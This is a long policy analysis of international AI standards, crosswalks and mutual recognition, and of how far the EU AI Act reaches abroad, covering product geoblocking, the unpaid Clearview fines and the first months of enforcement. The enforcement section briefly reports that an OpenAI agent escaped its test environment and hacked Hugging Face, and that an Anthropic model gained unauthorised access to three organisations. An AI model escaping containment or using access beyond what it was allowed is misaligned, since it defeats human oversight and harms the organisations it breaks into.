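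The United States traditionally leaves standards to industry, with NIST as a convenor and participant, but it has recently begun to compete more openly. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and said the centre would ensure American dominance of international AI standards. In its AI Action Plan, published the next month, the White House told officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. In February 2026 the centre launched an industry-led initiative on standards for AI agents, which also aims for American leadership abroad.

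The EU has similar concerns. Product Compliance Institute's *Results of the evaluation of the EU standardization strategy* (2025) reports that an official evaluation found weaknesses including the growing influence of non-EU actors and a shrinking pool of experts. The EU also exerts pressure itself. Hennessy and Mügge explain that a public authority can steer a standards body by paying for its work or endorsing its texts, and can also withdraw its support or publicly question the body's legitimacy. Developers in other countries may care little whether China, the US or the EU is shaping a text.

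Governments also interfere with one another's laws. In April 2025 American diplomats reportedly pressed the EU to drop its draft code of practice for general-purpose AI. A state under such pressure can still pass the law it wants, but a committee that works by consensus may have to weaken a standard until rivals accept it. If they cannot agree, each may promote its own text, which removes the advantage of a shared standard.

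One proposed remedy is to give governments an advisory role without control. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet domain names, has a governmental committee that advises its board, and the board must explain any rejection of that advice. NIST is testing another version for AI. It collects comments from anyone, writes a preliminary draft and passes it to a private standards body to develop.

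The Commission also has an advisory role in JTC 21, where its seven registered observers have no votes. In February 2025 they and their colleagues reviewed every draft and criticised, among other things, how detailed the technical requirements were. Their advice is hard to ignore because the Commission can refuse to cite the finished standard. An advisory role is more likely to limit a government's influence when several governments share the role and publish their advice.

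### Whether openness widens adoption

The internet protocols were free, but they spread largely because networks needed them to connect. ISO 9001, a quality management standard, is sold, and there are more than a million ISO 9001 certificates worldwide. This suggests that a modest price does not deter firms whose customers ask for a certificate. Neither example shows what would have happened at a different price, and there seems to be no direct comparison of free and paid AI standards.

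In an experiment reported in 2008, Philip Davis and colleagues made randomly selected articles in 11 scientific journals free to read. The free articles had many more downloads than the others but no more citations in the following year. Scientists at universities usually had access already, so the result may not apply to a small firm in Kenya. But it suggests why a standards body should not treat downloads as evidence of adoption.

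Recent changes in access offer a better test of whether price limits the use of standards. IEEE made several AI ethics standards free in January 2023, after selling some of them for a year or more. Researchers could compare their use before and after that date with the use of similar IEEE standards that remained for sale. They could do the same with the European standards that national bodies have opened to free access since 2024. They could measure use by counting mentions in contracts, purchasing rules and compliance documents, broken down by country and size of firm. Price was probably a barrier if use rose mainly among small firms and in poorer countries, but probably not if only page views rose.

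The effect of open authorship is harder to isolate, because bodies that let anyone take part also tend to publish free texts. To test it, a standards body could pay for the travel and time of randomly selected qualified applicants from countries that rarely take part. It could then track whether firms and regulators in the participants' countries adopted the resulting standard more often than those in similar countries without a participant. A single committee is too small a sample, so the body would need to do this across many standards and wait several years for the results.

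## Can one standard serve several legal systems?

Widespread adoption of a standard does not by itself save anyone work. If regulators in Brussels, Seoul and Brasília each wanted their own tests and documents, a developer that also followed an international standard would have four sets of work to do instead of three. What a shared standard saves depends on the degree of interoperability, and there are roughly four:

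- **Shared vocabulary:** two frameworks use the same terms with the same meanings.
- **Crosswalks:** a table matches the provisions of one framework with those of another.
- **Mutual acceptance:** an authority or buyer in one country accepts a test result or certificate from another.
- **Legal acceptance:** a firm that follows the standard counts as complying with the law, at least until somebody proves otherwise.

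None of these requires identical laws. Faveri and colleagues cite the standard shipping container, which travels through countries with different speed limits and rest rules for drivers. It works as long as no country insists on a container that won't fit the others' trucks and ships. AI is harder, because a bias audit is useful to a regulator only if it measures what that regulator's own law requires.

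### Shared vocabulary and crosswalks

ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI terminology, supplies much of the common vocabulary, so people in different jurisdictions can use a term such as "training" in the same sense. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, which iTeh Standards reproduces in part, took its definitions of "machine learning model", "training" and "prediction" from the standard. NIST says that its framework also shares some foundations with ISO/IEC 22989.

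Standards may define "risk" differently. ISO's general standard on risk management defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and that effect can be good or bad. The draft of EN 18286 defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. NIST (2025) uses the word for both benefits and harms in a document written with Singapore's regulator. Two firms using different definitions could therefore assess different things in their "risk assessments".

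A crosswalk helps a firm that knows one framework understand another. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists tables that match the AI Risk Management Framework with several ISO/IEC standards and with guidance from Singapore, Japan and South Korea. Singapore's framework, AI Verify, is a voluntary set of tests and process checks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk* describes the original American–Singaporean table, from October 2023, as a guide to using one framework to meet the criteria of the other.

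For example, under the NIST framework, an organisation should plan how to monitor and periodically review its risk management, including who is responsible and how often to do it. One row of NIST's crosswalk with the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 matches this with the ISO/IEC clauses on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment. A compliance officer whose firm already follows ISO/IEC 42001 can use that row to see which of the firm's documents might also meet the NIST recommendation.

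She still has to read them, because a crosswalk matches topics without measuring how much of a requirement the firm has met. In the table from NIST (2023), one American provision on risk policies corresponds to 17 items in AI Verify, under nine headings from reproducibility to fairness. The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) matches one AI Verify item with five ISO/IEC 42001 controls on resources such as data, computing and staff. NIST's comparison with Japan's guidelines for business marks some topics "no differences noted", but NIST warns that this "does not imply that no differences are present".

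Neither government has promised to accept the other's framework in place of its own, and both frameworks are voluntary, so a crosswalk between them satisfies no legal duty. A harmonised standard contains a similar table with much greater consequences. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses with the AI Act's requirements. The draft of EN 18286 had one annex for the Act and another for ISO/IEC 42001. A provider can use the annex on the Act to show a regulator which legal duties the standard covers, while the annex on ISO/IEC 42001 only helps the provider find related clauses.

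### Certificates and test results from abroad

A certificate is useful abroad only if people there trust whoever issued it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers that audit firms against ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, can check that a certifier meets these requirements. Accreditation bodies also examine one another under an arrangement created by the International Accreditation Forum, and those that pass treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. A hospital in São Paulo could then trust a certifier accredited in London as much as one accredited in Brazil.

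Under this arrangement, accreditation bodies recognise each other only for particular kinds of certification, and a certifier can issue certificates without any accreditation. A careful buyer therefore has to check whether a certificate is accredited and whether the recognition covers that kind of certification. The arrangement also does not oblige a government to accept a certificate as proof that a firm obeys the law.

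Governments have made less progress accepting one another's evidence about AI models. In 2024 several countries' AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, formed an international network. According to Faveri and colleagues, one of its aims was to promote mutual recognition of national risk assessments. In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers all examined Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could affect the results. Regulators would need to agree on methods before they could safely rely on one another's tests.

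Countries using the same standard would not need to agree on a pass mark. Suppose a test finds that a recruitment tool selects women at 85% of the rate for men. The tool would pass in a country that requires at least 80% and fail in one that requires 90%, but the developer would have paid for only one test.

The AI Act allows for mutual acceptance of assessments. Under Article 39, an assessment body outside the EU can do the work of a European one if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets equivalent requirements. Under WTO rules, members must also accept one another's assessments of goods "whenever possible", provided they are satisfied the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. In both cases, the importing side decides what is equivalent.

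A jurisdiction can also withdraw recognition for reasons unrelated to safety. The EU and Switzerland used to accept each other's assessments of medical devices, including diagnostic software. When new EU rules took effect in May 2021, the EU declined to update the agreement because of a wider dispute about its relations with Switzerland. The Swiss had written closely matching rules and their manufacturers used the same standards as before, but they had to appoint representatives in the EU and change their labels. The EU also stopped recognising certificates from the Swiss assessment body. Swiss Medtech, the industry association, had estimated the cost at 114 million francs initially and 75 million a year after that.

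### Why the EU did not rely on ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 once seemed likely to gain legal acceptance in Europe. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* notes that European standards bodies generally defer to existing ISO and IEC texts. In January 2024, the law firm DLA Piper (2024) told clients that CEN and CENELEC were expected to adopt the standard, and that it would therefore become a harmonised standard. They adopted it in March 2026, but adoption did not make it a harmonised standard.

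Smith recalls in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that officials in the Commission's AI Office had already said in May 2024 that the standard and the adopted Act did not completely match.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, an October 2024 brief by the Commission's in-house scientists at the Joint Research Centre, gives the fullest explanation. Its main objection is that existing international standards tend to address risks to the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

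Suppose a recruitment tool marks down applicants who have taken long career breaks, many of them mothers. A developer concerned with its own objectives might decide that lawsuits are unlikely and that retraining the model would cost too much. Under the AI Act, the harm to the applicants matters even if the developer would never have to pay for it. The draft of EN 18286 counts interference with fundamental rights as harm. To judge how severe a harm is, a provider must consider how many people the system affects, whether the harm is reversible, and whether children are among those at risk.

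ISO/IEC 42001 also requires a firm to assess how its systems affect individuals and society, so the contrast is less sharp than it appears in the brief. The firm decides how to weigh those effects against its other aims. A provider makes a similar judgment under the AI Act, but a regulator can reject it.

The scientists' other main objection is that international standards focus on organisations, whereas the Act regulates products. In *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, a presentation for BSI, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) explain the practical difference. An auditor under ISO/IEC 42001 checks whether an organisation governs AI responsibly, while one under EN 18286 checks whether the provider's quality management ensures that each AI system complies with the Act throughout its life. A company with three high-risk products could hold one ISO/IEC 42001 certificate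 for its whole business, but under EN 18286 it would need separate evidence for each product.

Naderi and colleagues also compare ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 17 of the Act, which lists what a provider's quality management system must include:

| Article 17 requirement | What ISO/IEC 42001 offers, according to Naderi and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act, including conformity assessment | No equivalent |
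| Design, verification and validation of each AI system | Requirements for the process, with controls the firm can select |
| Procedures for managing data | Controls the firm can select |
| Monitoring of the system after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
| Reports of serious incidents to the authorities | No equivalent |
| Communication with authorities and assessment bodies | No equivalent |

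BSI sells certification and training, so it benefits if firms conclude that they need both standards. Its comparison also slightly understates what ISO/IEC 42001 covers, since that standard has a control on telling users about incidents. The Act's duty is still stronger, because a provider must report a serious incident to the authorities, normally within 15 days.

### What each standard is worth

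An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives a provider no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. It is useful evidence for part of the compliance work, since Naderi and colleagues find that the standard overlaps heavily with EN 18286 on leadership, planning, documents and internal review. The Joint Research Centre also thought the European standard could refer to some ISO/IEC 42001 clauses. But the provider must still show that each high-risk system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight.

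The Act does not require a certificate under either standard. Article 43 lets providers assess their own systems for most of the listed high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, and it does not require deployers to undergo an assessment. Naderi and colleagues are therefore wrong to tell firms that any provider or deployer of high-risk AI in the EU will need a third-party assessment.

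EN 18286 is much more useful to a provider in the EU but harder to use elsewhere, because the draft defines its central concept, quality, as meeting regulatory requirements that include at least the AI Act. Naderi and colleagues concluded that an auditor could fully assess a provider outside the Act's high-risk rules against about 47% of the standard and would have to reinterpret another 37%. The remaining 16% would have little meaning without the Act's duties.

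A Brazilian developer with no European customers would probably be in a similar position. It could add Brazilian requirements to the laws its quality system covers, because the draft's wording, "at least", allows additions. EN 18286 would then be useful for organising the work, but no Brazilian authority would have to accept the result.

### A standard that medical regulators share

Regulators can share a management standard if it is designed for them. Makers of medical devices, including AI diagnostic software, use ISO 13485 for quality management. The EU cites the European version as a harmonised standard for its medical device rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has included ISO 13485 in its own regulation, with some additions, since 2 February 2026. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States run a joint programme that lets a manufacturer have one audit instead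 of five. The audit covers ISO 13485 and each country's extra requirements.

ISO 13485 is subtitled "Requirements for regulatory purposes" and covers subjects that regulators care about, such as complaints, traceability and reports to authorities. EN 18286 has a similar phrase in its title, and Naderi and colleagues describe ISO 13485 as the closest model for EN 18286's clauses on products. An international committee could in principle write an equivalent of ISO 13485 for AI.

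Serving several legal systems would be harder for an AI standard than it was for ISO 13485. Medical device regulators have worked since the early 1990s to make their rules more alike, and they broadly agree on what a medical device is and what its maker must prove. AI laws do not yet have this much in common. Texas bans AI developed with certain harmful aims, while the EU sets detailed duties for listed uses, whatever the developer intended. A standard could describe good testing for both, but the results would be evidence on different legal questions.

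### When a common standard saves money

An invented example shows how much the saving depends on acceptance. A developer sells one AI system in four jurisdictions. It would cost 100 to satisfy each of them separately, or 400 in all. Following a common standard also costs 100, and each jurisdiction accepts this work for a share *s* of its requirements. If every requirement costs the same to meet, the developer pays for the standard and then for whatever each jurisdiction does not accept:

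total cost = 100 + 4 × 100 × (1 − *s*)

If *s* is 0.6, the total is 260 and the developer saves 140. If *s* is 0.2, the total is 420, which is 20 more than without the standard. The developer breaks even when *s* is 0.25. The break-even value is 0.5 with two jurisdictions and 0.1 with ten, so common standards suit firms that sell in many countries better than firms that sell in one or two.

If one jurisdiction does not accept the standard, the developer saves less but may still save something. For example, if three of the four accept it for 60% of their requirements and the fourth accepts it for none, the total is 320 and the developer still saves 80.

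The formula does not include the number of other firms that follow the standard. The saving comes from legal acceptance, so wider adoption would lower the developer's costs only if it persuaded a regulator to accept more of the work.

Many American device makers had followed ISO 13485 for years in order to sell abroad, while also meeting separate American rules on quality management. The FDA forecast that incorporating the standard into its own rules would save the industry more than $500 million a year, net of costs. That saving would come from the regulator's decision, made long after firms had adopted the standard. The forecast is by the agency that made the change, and nobody has yet had time to check it.

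In practice, requirements do not all cost the same. ISO/IEC 42001 overlaps with EN 18286 mostly on policies, roles and documents, which a firm can write once for all its products. But it has to repeat much of the design, testing and monitoring for each system. If a regulator accepted the standard for 60% of its requirements, and those requirements made up only 20% of the cost, the developer would still pay 420. A crosswalk with many matching clauses can therefore lead a firm to overestimate its savings.

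### What a partial overlap can still do

Supporters of common standards can reply that a firm learns from following a standard even if no regulator accepts it. A developer that has followed ISO/IEC 42001 should know which AI systems it has, who is responsible for each and how it decided to treat their risks. It will need this information under almost any AI law. Smith notes that the draft of EN 18286 included notes for firms that already used ISO/IEC 42001, and BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* confirms that the published standard explains how the two standards correspond.

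This could save money too. In the invented example, suppose no jurisdiction accepts the standard, but the experience of following it cuts the cost of complying in each one by 25%. The developer would pay 100 for the standard and 75 in each of the four jurisdictions, for a total of 400, the same as without the standard. If the reduction were 40%, the developer would save 60 without any legal acceptance. It would still have to prove compliance in each jurisdiction, and any regulator could reject the proof.

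A ministry drafting its first AI law could also borrow the standard's terms or procedures, which would make the standard easier to accept later. That benefit would not appear in any single firm's accounts.

The strength of this reply depends on how much cheaper the work becomes, and there is little good evidence on that. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate that complying with the Act will add €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of certain high-risk systems. Even if the estimate is right, it does not show how much of the work a firm could reuse outside the EU.

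Better evidence would come from firms that sell the same AI system under several laws. Researchers could record staff hours, audit fees and testing costs for each jurisdiction, and record the cost of following the common standard separately. They would also need to record which documents each regulator accepted unchanged, which the firm reworked and which it produced from scratch. This would separate the savings due to legal acceptance from those due to learning, and measure both in money rather than by counting matching clauses.

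Simply comparing firms with and without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be misleading, because well-organised firms are probably more likely to seek one and would find compliance cheaper anyway. Researchers could instead follow the same firms as a regulator begins to accept a standard. American device makers are one such case, since the FDA's new rule took effect in February 2026. For AI, researchers could recruit providers before the EU's first high-risk duties apply in December 2027. They could then compare the cost of preparing for EN 18286 between firms that had already built an ISO/IEC 42001 system and similar firms that had not.

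## How far does AI law reach beyond its territory?

A firm that has paid to comply with the EU AI Act can sell the compliant product everywhere, or sell it only in Europe and a different version elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung had to forecast that choice in 2022, before the Act became law. Since then, companies have made many such choices, legislatures outside Europe have passed AI laws, and regulators have tried to punish firms with no office in their territory. So far, territorial law by itself seems to have less influence abroad than its supporters hoped.

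### One version for the world or one for Europe

The EU required new phones to have a USB-C port from the end of 2024. Making two kinds of iPhone would have been expensive, and in September 2023 Apple changed the port worldwide. Another EU law required Apple to allow rival app stores, and in March 2024 Apple began allowing them, but only in the EU. iPhone users in Japan did not get them until December 2025, when a similar Japanese law took effect.

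Most AI products are easier to divide than a phone. They run on the developer's servers, so the developer can look up a user's country and then switch off a feature, add a notice or refuse the connection. Companies have repeatedly treated Europe differently in this way:

| Product | What the company did | When Europeans got it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Blocked Italy at the end of March 2023, after an order from the privacy regulator | Four weeks later |
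| Bard (Google) | Left the EU out of a launch in 180 countries in May 2023 | July 2023 |
| Meta AI | Paused its European launch in June 2024 | March 2025, as a text-only chat |
| Apple Intelligence | Announced in June 2024 that EU users would not get it that year | Spring 2025, on iPhones |
| Sora (OpenAI's video generator) | Launched in December 2024 without the EU or the UK | February 2025 |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Denied a licence for this multimodal model, released in April 2025, to developers based in the EU | Europeans may use other firms' products that contain it |

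These companies were mostly responding to privacy or competition law, so the table is only indirect evidence about the AI Act. It suggests that firms are more likely to delay a product than to abandon Europe. But the changes they made for Europe often applied only there. When OpenAI returned to Italy, it added an age check for Italians and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training, but it offered neither to Kenyans at the time.

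Some changes did spread beyond Europe. Three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of model training. In 2018 Microsoft extended the GDPR's main rights to consumers worldwide. Facebook promised the same privacy settings everywhere that spring, but it also moved the contracts of about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish company to its American one, which left those users without the protection of EU law.

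A company can also apply part of its response to a problem worldwide and the rest only where the law requires it. In January 2026, after the chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, the social network X said that users everywhere could no longer use the Grok account on X to edit photos to show real people in revealing clothes. It blocked users from generating such images from scratch only where the law forbade it. Regulators in several countries had objected, so the worldwide change was not due to the EU alone.

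The same difficulty arises with the EU's rule, in effect since August 2026, that AI-generated content must carry a machine-readable mark. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI has signed the related EU code and marks content with both C2PA data and an invisible watermark. But because OpenAI began adding C2PA data to images in early 2024 and China has required labels since September 2025, a mark on an image made in Nairobi is weak evidence of a Brussels effect.

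A *de facto* Brussels effect requires companies to apply the EU's rules to customers outside the EU too. *Artificial Intelligence Governance Beyond Borders* (Musthafa and Arundhati, 2025) finds such an effect because American and Chinese companies comply with the AI Act to reach the EU market, but that is how territorial law is meant to work.

### Rules on how a model is trained

Rules about training are harder to confine to one region. A developer trains a model once, serves it to everyone, and can't easily remove the influence of particular data afterwards. Training a second model for Europe would be very expensive. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million.

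Two of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have effects outside the EU. Providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets rights holders opt out of having their work copied for training by commercial developers. If a developer leaves a European newspaper's articles out of the training data, they are missing from the model in every country. Providers must also publish a summary of their training data, which rights holders outside the EU can read too.

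A developer can still limit a law's effect outside its territory. Meta excluded European users' posts from the training data for the first European version of Meta AI but continued to use posts from people elsewhere. The exclusion changed the model for everyone, but it protected only Europeans' data.

The developer can also train a model somewhere with more permissive law. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, describes how Google did something similar with Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where courts accepted the copying as fair use, and then offered the search service in Europe. European copyright law did not apply to the scanning because it happened elsewhere.

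The photo agency Getty Images had the same problem when it sued Stability AI, a British developer, in London. During the trial in 2025, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in the UK. In November, the High Court rejected Getty's argument that the model itself was an infringing copy.

The AI Act's drafters tried to close this gap with a recital stating that providers who sell a model in the EU should follow the copyright rule wherever they train it. But a recital helps courts interpret a law and does not create a duty alone, so a provider could argue that EU copyright law never covered copying done in Virginia. If courts follow the recital, the copyright rule is one of the AI Act's rules most likely to change products worldwide, because a developer could avoid it only by withholding the model from the EU or training another.

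### What other legislatures have borrowed

No major economy has copied the AI Act as a whole. Several have borrowed its central idea of stricter duties for riskier uses.

| Jurisdiction | Status | Relation to the EU Act |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Passed in December 2024, in force since 22 January 2026 | Similar duties for "high-impact" AI, but no list of banned practices and much lower fines |
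| Kazakhstan | Signed in November 2025, in force since January 2026 | Risk levels and bans on some practices |
| Vietnam | Passed in December 2025, in force since March 2026 | Three risk levels, with the strictest duties for high-risk systems |
| Brazil | Passed by the Senate in December 2024, still before the Chamber of Deputies at the end of 2025 | Bans, a list of high-risk uses and fines based on revenue |
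| Japan | Passed in May 2025, fully in force since September 2025 | A different path: promotes AI, asks firms to cooperate and sets no fines |
| Colorado | Passed in May 2024, replaced in May 2026 before it applied | The original had duties for high-risk systems; the replacement is narrower |
| Texas | Passed in June 2025, in force since January 2026 | A different path: bans AI developed with certain harmful aims |
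| California | Signed in September 2025, in force since January 2026 | A different path for frontier AI: published safety plans and incident reports |

Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) calls the Chinese and South Korean rules "altogether distinct paradigms". That description fits China, which concentrates on controlling content and began requiring AI labels eleven months before the EU did, but it overstates how much South Korea differs from the EU. South Korea's high-impact uses, like the EU's high-risk uses, include recruitment and lending. Its legislators seem to have taken the EU's categories but left out most of the EU's sanctions.

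Musthafa and Arundhati also count the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) as an example of EU influence because its policy documents contain elements of the Act. Vietnam's law is better evidence from the region, because ASEAN's main guide on AI is voluntary and appeared in February 2024, before the EU had adopted the Act.

In the United States, the states closest to the EU's approach have retreated from it. Texas legislators first considered a bill much like Colorado's, then passed a far lighter one. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill on high-risk AI in March 2025. New York instead followed California in December 2025, with a law on frontier developers. The EU has also postponed its high-risk rules, which weakens its example because ministries elsewhere can't yet see whether the rules work.

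The US federal government has opposed strict regulation at home and abroad. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He softened his tone a little in early November 2026, saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). A smaller country that wants to copy the AI Act now has to consider the American response as well as the cost to its own firms.

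### Collecting a fine from Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, copies photographs of faces from the internet and sells a search engine for them, mainly to police forces. A customer uploads a picture of someone and gets back other pictures of that person with links to their sources. The database includes millions of Europeans who never agreed to be in it, so European regulators have used the GDPR against the company.

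Italy fined Clearview €20 million in March 2022, Greece €20 million that July, France €20 million that October and the Netherlands €30.5 million in September 2024. Further penalties for ignoring orders bring the total to roughly €100 million. *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon with Italy's IrpiMedia, found that Clearview had paid nothing. When the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in October 2025, it said the company was still ignoring the authorities.

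The Greek regulator could not deliver its decision to Clearview. It sent the papers through the foreign ministry to the consulate in New York, where nobody from the company collected them. Greece's revenue authority would normally collect such a fine, but Clearview has no business in Greece and no treaty requires American courts to enforce the penalty. One Greek official told Solomon that the regulator had wanted to "name and shame" and did not expect to be paid.

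The GDPR required Clearview to appoint a representative in the EU, but Clearview never did. The AI Act has a similar rule for foreign providers, and that rule will fail in the same way with any firm willing to ignore it.

Clearview says it has no customers in the EU, so regulators can't threaten it with the loss of European sales. The case also shows that EU rules don't always spread when a product is hard to divide by country. Clearview's former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said that nobody can tell from a photo whether someone is French, so the company could not delete only French residents' data. A firm with many European customers might have changed the whole database, but Clearview had little reason to change anything.

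The law had some effect within Europe. Sweden's privacy regulator fined the country's police in 2021 for using Clearview, and the Dutch regulator has warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could be fined too. This probably helps keep European police from using Clearview's service, but it doesn't remove Europeans' faces from the database.

Regulators and campaigners are now targeting the people who run Clearview. The Dutch regulator told Solomon that it was investigating whether the company's directors were personally liable. noyb filed its complaint under an Austrian law that allows prison sentences, and pointed out that executives would be at particular risk if they travelled to Europe. Similarly, Turkey arrested the French officer in the *Lotus* case after he came into port.

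Britain is the only European country where Clearview has appealed against a fine. The Information Commissioner fined it £7.5 million in May 2022. In 2023 a tribunal held that the Commissioner had no power to do so, because the company served foreign law enforcement agencies. A higher tribunal reversed this in October 2025, finding that Clearview's work related to monitoring UK residents' behaviour and that having foreign governments as customers did not put it beyond British law, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

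Clearview appealed again. The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 and does not appear to have ruled yet. The judges have to decide whether Clearview itself monitors people in the UK, whether its work relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether serving foreign states exempts it (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview also argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

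The case would continue even if the Commissioner won. RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* notes that the higher tribunal left the lower one to decide whether Clearview broke the law and how large any fine should be. More than four years after the fine, British courts are still deciding whether the regulator could impose it. If they uphold the fine, the regulator would have to collect it from a company in New York.

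An Illinois law that lets people sue companies for collecting their biometric data without consent achieved more. To settle one such case, Clearview agreed in May 2022 to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses across the United States. In March 2025 a federal judge approved another settlement, which gave the people affected a 23% stake, then worth about $52 million, in the company. The law had these effects even though Illinois is a much smaller market than the EU, because American courts could make Clearview comply.

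Unpaid fines do not always mean that a law has failed. Ireland's privacy regulator supervises Meta, Google and TikTok, which have their European headquarters there. It has received barely €20 million of the roughly €4.5 billion in fines it has imposed, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court must confirm an Irish fine before the company has to pay, and the large companies appeal. They may win some cases, but if they lose, Ireland can reach their assets.

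### The first months of AI Act enforcement

The Commission gained its powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and order changes. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the evaluation unit has 36 staff, which is few for checking the world's most advanced models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The bulletin Agence Europe reported more than 30 recipients. Providers of the riskiest models had to answer additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler runs a firm that represents foreign providers in the EU, so he has seen the process from their side.

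The AI Office soon looked more closely at two foreign developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), summarising Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission has confirmed the requests in general terms but has not publicly named the two companies.

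Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts most research and testing before a model reaches the market. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission says that providers' duties for advanced models last from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, replied that the Act is product legislation, built on ideas such as placing something on the market, and that there is no clear consensus on models still in testing. If the narrower reading is right, a model could break into a European company's systems during a test in California and the AI Act would not apply, though other laws might.

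The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report required by the Act on an earlier incident, in May. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have taken any of these steps or fined a model provider.

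OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in Dublin and many European customers, so their cooperation is weak evidence of what a provider with neither would do. To reach such a provider, the Commission may have to work through other companies. A ban on AI systems that undress people in photographs without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is already asking Google, Apple and Meta how these apps reach users through their platforms. The apps' developers can be small and hard to find, so removing an app from a store is much easier than collecting a fine from its developer.

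### Whether firms move to escape the rules

Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to a country with looser rules while still serving customers in a stricter one. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move to permissive countries, which would make avoiding safety rules a competitive advantage. The warning is plausible, but the article gives no example of a developer doing this.

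Lancieri and colleagues describe a game in which a government regulates and a firm then complies, leaves the market or moves the regulated activity abroad. If the firm moves the activity, the government can tolerate it or extend the law to foreign conduct. Digital firms can move more easily than car makers because customs officers can't seize an online service at a port. Even so, Lancieri and colleagues call evasion "relatively rare", partly because firms expect governments to respond.

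The record of the largest AI companies supports them. Google, Meta and OpenAI all delayed products in Europe but later released them there, presumably because European customers were worth the trouble. Firms may be more tempted to train their models where copyright law is looser, an arbitrage similar to that of Google Books, because they give up no customers by doing so. The AI Act's recital on copyright is an attempt to stop this.

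A firm that wants European users but has no European office falls somewhere between OpenAI and Clearview. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek told Italy's privacy regulator that EU law did not apply to it, and the regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Its app also disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. A year later DeepSeek made binding commitments to Italy's competition authority to warn users more clearly that its answers could be false. This concession was easy to make, and anyone in Italy could still download DeepSeek's open models and run them without the company's help.

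The reply that large firms seldom abandon large markets is therefore sound, but it doesn't cover small firms, firms whose victims are not their customers, or countries whose markets a developer could easily do without.

Companies that stay in Europe also don't necessarily apply European rules elsewhere. Lancieri and colleagues predict fragmented AI regulation with occasional cooperation, rather than a Brussels effect or full harmonisation, because governments see too much at stake to let others set the rules. The laws passed since 2024 fit that forecast fairly well, though the risk categories borrowed from the EU suggest that it has influenced ideas more than Lancieri and colleagues allow.

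### What would settle the question

Researchers could test the effect on products directly by opening accounts with the same AI services in Paris, Nairobi and Toronto and recording the features, notices and safeguards in each city before and after an EU rule takes effect. The AI Act's staggered dates allow more than one such comparison. Since 2 December 2026, systems that were on the market before August have also had to mark the content they generate, and the rules for recruitment tools and credit scoring follow a year later. If a new safeguard appeared in all three cities soon after its European date, the EU rule would be a likely cause, especially at firms that don't sell in China or another place with a similar rule. If it appeared only in Paris, the rule's effect on the product would have been limited to the EU.

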